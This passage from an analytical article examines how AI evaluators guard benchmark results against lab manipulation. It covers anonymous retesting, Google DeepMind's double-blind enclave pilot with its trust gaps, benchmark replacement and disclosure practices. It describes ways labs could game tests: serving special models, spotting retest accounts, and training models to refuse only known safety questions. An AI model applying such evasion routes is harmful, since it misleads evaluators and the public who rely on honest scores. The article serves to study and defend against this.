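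Keeping questions private doesn't help if the lab supplies a special model for the test. Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that when a lab gives the company a private endpoint, it is "totally possible" that the model behind it differs from the one the public gets. Artificial Analysis therefore has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. It registers accounts that don't use its own web domain, then runs its intelligence and speed tests on the public model without the lab knowing who is running them.

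The policy would catch a case like Llama 4 Maverick, or a lab that tested a model with more computing power than customers get. But the check can only happen after release, and by then the launch-day score has already appeared in the announcement and the news.

It would also miss small differences. Hill-Smith said the company runs its tests enough times to keep the index accurate to within about one point, 95% of the time. The difference between two results would then be accurate only to within about 1.4 points. A lab could supply a version that scored one point higher than the public one, and the difference could be due to chance. In October, the top two models were one point apart.

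A determined lab might also identify the anonymous accounts an evaluator uses for a retest. If it kept the questions from the first round, it could look for the same questions coming from other accounts and serve those accounts the better model. This would be fraud, and other labs would have strong reason to expose it. An evaluator could make its accounts harder to identify by saving some questions for the retest.

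Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published the results of these checks, how many models it has checked, or what it would do if a model failed. The policy probably still deters labs, since Artificial Analysis tells them about it, but a published record of matching scores would be good evidence that launch-day results can be trusted. The best public examples of such comparisons are Epoch AI's test of the released o3 on FrontierMath and LMArena's ranking of the public Maverick, and both found much weaker results than at launch.

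Retesting the public model can't detect training toward a benchmark, because that model had the same training as the one the lab supplied and will do equally well on the test.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An evaluator could keep its questions from the lab by running the model itself, but it would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which labs seldom share because a copy could leak. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a method that hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google.

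The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the data inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they expect, and a mismatch means that the software is different. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

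1. The lab prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts an enclave in a data centre and pays for it. The only special power this gives them is to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise with.
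5. Each side sends its files to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out confidential parts, but blacked-out code can only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they have agreed should get them.

The approved list lets the lab keep its model's workings secret without exposing the evaluator's questions to code that might copy them. Even a secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying large tables of numbers. If the hidden code can use only those operations, it can't send anything out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what it computes.

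#### What the pilot tested

Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model several versions behind Google's latest. It ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, with software called PySyft from the non-profit OpenMined. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so no outside judge model saw them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

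Neither the paper nor the announcement gives a score. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could complete such a test with real secrets on both sides, but not whether the secrecy changes the result. A next experiment could give the same model both the reserved AILuminate questions and equally difficult ones that labs have already seen. If the model behaved better on the familiar ones, that would suggest its safety record partly reflected preparation for the test.

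In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI tried the method without protecting anything valuable. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, according to Trask and colleagues. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes that trial as useful feedback on what the system still lacked. The organisations that ran the Google pilot claim it was the world's first, which is plausible because few others have tried.

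#### The trust that remains

An enclave is designed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, which would have to conspire with the chip's manufacturer to break in. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on which software was running. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and the engineers judged it too hard to rewrite using only public components. AVERI knowingly accepted that this kept it from inspecting all the code or confirming that the code stuck to the approved list, which was the safeguard meant to stop the questions from getting out.

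Trask and colleagues, half of whom are affiliated with Google, disclose all of these gaps. OpenMined also lists Google among its early funders. The pilot protects well against accidents, such as a log of test questions ending up in a training set. It protects less well against deliberate cheating by Google, although the company would have to tamper with its own security system, which is much riskier than quietly reading a log.

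Enclaves can also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it audited a system in which Meta uses enclaves to process private messages (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protections. One lesson was never to trust data that the fingerprint doesn't cover. In the Google procedure, the fingerprint covers the software, but no step proves that the weights are the ones Google's customers use. A lab could still supply a special model, so the evaluator would also need to retest the public one anonymously.

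Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips, all protected and securely connected. Trask and colleagues leave this to future work. They found that encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, and that legal agreements and code review slowed the pilot more. Those delays are a problem for launch-day validation, when an evaluator may have only a few days. For now, double-blind testing seems better suited to government safety tests, where the questions themselves can be dangerous.

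Safety evaluators have a further reason to want privacy from the lab. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, their independence or results are hard to trust. A lab that can read a safety evaluator's questions can train its model to refuse those particular requests while still complying with similar ones. NIST, the US national standards body, has announced that OpenMined and CAISI, a government centre for testing AI, have agreed to research private evaluations.

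Enclaves could also help outsiders check results from private tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which an enclave certifies a benchmark result. Readers could then confirm that a score came from a stated test without seeing the questions, but they still couldn't tell whether the questions were good.

### Replacing the test

Evaluators keep replacing their tests because none of these measures stops a lab from writing thousands of its own tasks that resemble the test. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that there was "no silver bullet to defeat that other than building new stuff".

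A new test is most useful at launch, before labs have had a chance to train for it. Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 on the day Artificial Analysis added it to the index, so the first models scored had already finished training. Those scores should be the least inflated the test ever produces, although labs could have practised on similar tasks because the first version of FrontierCode had been out since June.

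New tests can also be closer to real work. Artificial Analysis says the projects in AA-Briefcase represent several weeks of work and come with thousands of source files. GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis removed in the same update, is multiple-choice. A buyer who wants an assistant for office projects learns more from the newer test, even if no lab was training toward the older one.

The main drawback of updating an index is that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points on 6 August, and about a month later the same model scored 51 on a newer version of the index. The company's Progress Index, which covers the main models since November 2022, will help people who study trends, but not someone who compares a 63 in an old press release with a 58 in a new one.

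Replacing tests often makes each one harder to target. Terminal-Bench 2.1 joined the index in June and left in September, after less than three months. A lab whose training run lasts longer than that can't be sure the test will still count when its model comes out. But Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced it, has harder tasks of the same general kind, so practice at typing commands in a terminal would still have helped.

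A new version of a benchmark can help check what models learned from training for the old one. If that training also helps with new and harder tasks, the model has probably learned something useful. Artificial Analysis could publish results from both versions side by side for a few weeks after every change. This would show which models dropped and make it easier to spot a change that happened to favour a customer.

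Each new test becomes a target for labs as soon as the evaluator publishes its weight. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in a 28 October post about version 5 that people underrate how hard independent evaluation is. If he is also right that raising scores is better understood than designing meaningful tests, labs can adapt to each new benchmark more easily than evaluators can produce the next one, and each replacement will stay useful for less time as models improve.

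### What evaluators disclose

Disclosure takes little work compared with writing a new benchmark. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series from an international network of government testing bodies, advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Most of the main evaluators do this well for their methods. Artificial Analysis even publishes its prompts, and discloses that it withholds results affected by repeated connection failures. Its four principles for evaluations include transparency, but none deals with payment or private access.

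Evaluators are less consistent about money and access:

| Evaluator | Money and other ties | Access before release | Private tests each lab has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Types of customer, but no list of the labs that pay | Mentions it in some launch posts, without the terms | No regular count |
| Arena | Names some customers, without dates or amounts | Publishes its rules and marks some scores "preliminary" | No regular count |
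| ARC Prize | Says sponsors can't delay or edit results | Publishes its rules, including a 30-day limit for results after release | No regular count |
| Epoch AI | Names OpenAI as the funder of FrontierMath, since December 2024 | Says how many FrontierMath problems OpenAI can see | No regular count |
| METR | Takes no payment from labs; discloses free computing and personal ties | Describes the terms in its reports, including a lab's right to approve them | Lists its reports |

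METR discloses the most, perhaps because it has no customers to protect. Arena's rules for private testing are now fairly detailed, but readers still can't find out how many versions were privately tested for a particular score.

If readers knew how many versions of a model a lab had tested, they could discount the launch-day rating of the best of 27 versions but not that of a model tested once. The number would matter less under a ranking rule that gives labs no advantage from submitting extra copies, like the one Hays and colleagues propose, but Arena hasn't announced that it will adopt one. Labs may object that the number reveals something about how they develop models, which Arena could address by publishing a range, such as "more than ten".

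The information also has to reach the people who see the score. OpenAI's launch pages didn't mention the private testing of GPT-5.6, and put the harness used for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in a footnote. An evaluator could let a lab use its name or charts only if the lab prints the harness, the version of the test and any private access next to the score. The lab could quote another evaluator's number instead, so the condition would work best if several evaluators adopted it together.

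### Which links each measure weakens

The table below sets each measure against the links in the loop between labs and evaluators.

| Measure | Evaluators depend on labs for access and income | Labs choose which results to advertise | Labs train toward the score | The score loses its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests | No effect | No effect | Weakens training on the test itself, but not on similar tasks | Slows it, though outsiders can't check for faulty questions |
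| Anonymous retesting | Reduces reliance on the lab's private connection, but only after release | Can expose a special version behind a launch-day score | No effect | No effect |
| Double-blind evaluation | Hides the questions from the lab, but the lab still has to agree to the test | No effect | Weakens training on the test itself, including by accident | Slows it, if the method can handle the largest models |
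| Replacing tests | No effect | Makes old claims out of date, but gives labs new scores to choose from | Weakens it briefly, until labs adapt | Restores meaning for a time, at the cost of comparability |
| Disclosure | Leaves the dependence in place, but lets readers allow for it | Weakens it if the caveats appear next to the score | No effect | Lets readers discount some inflated scores |
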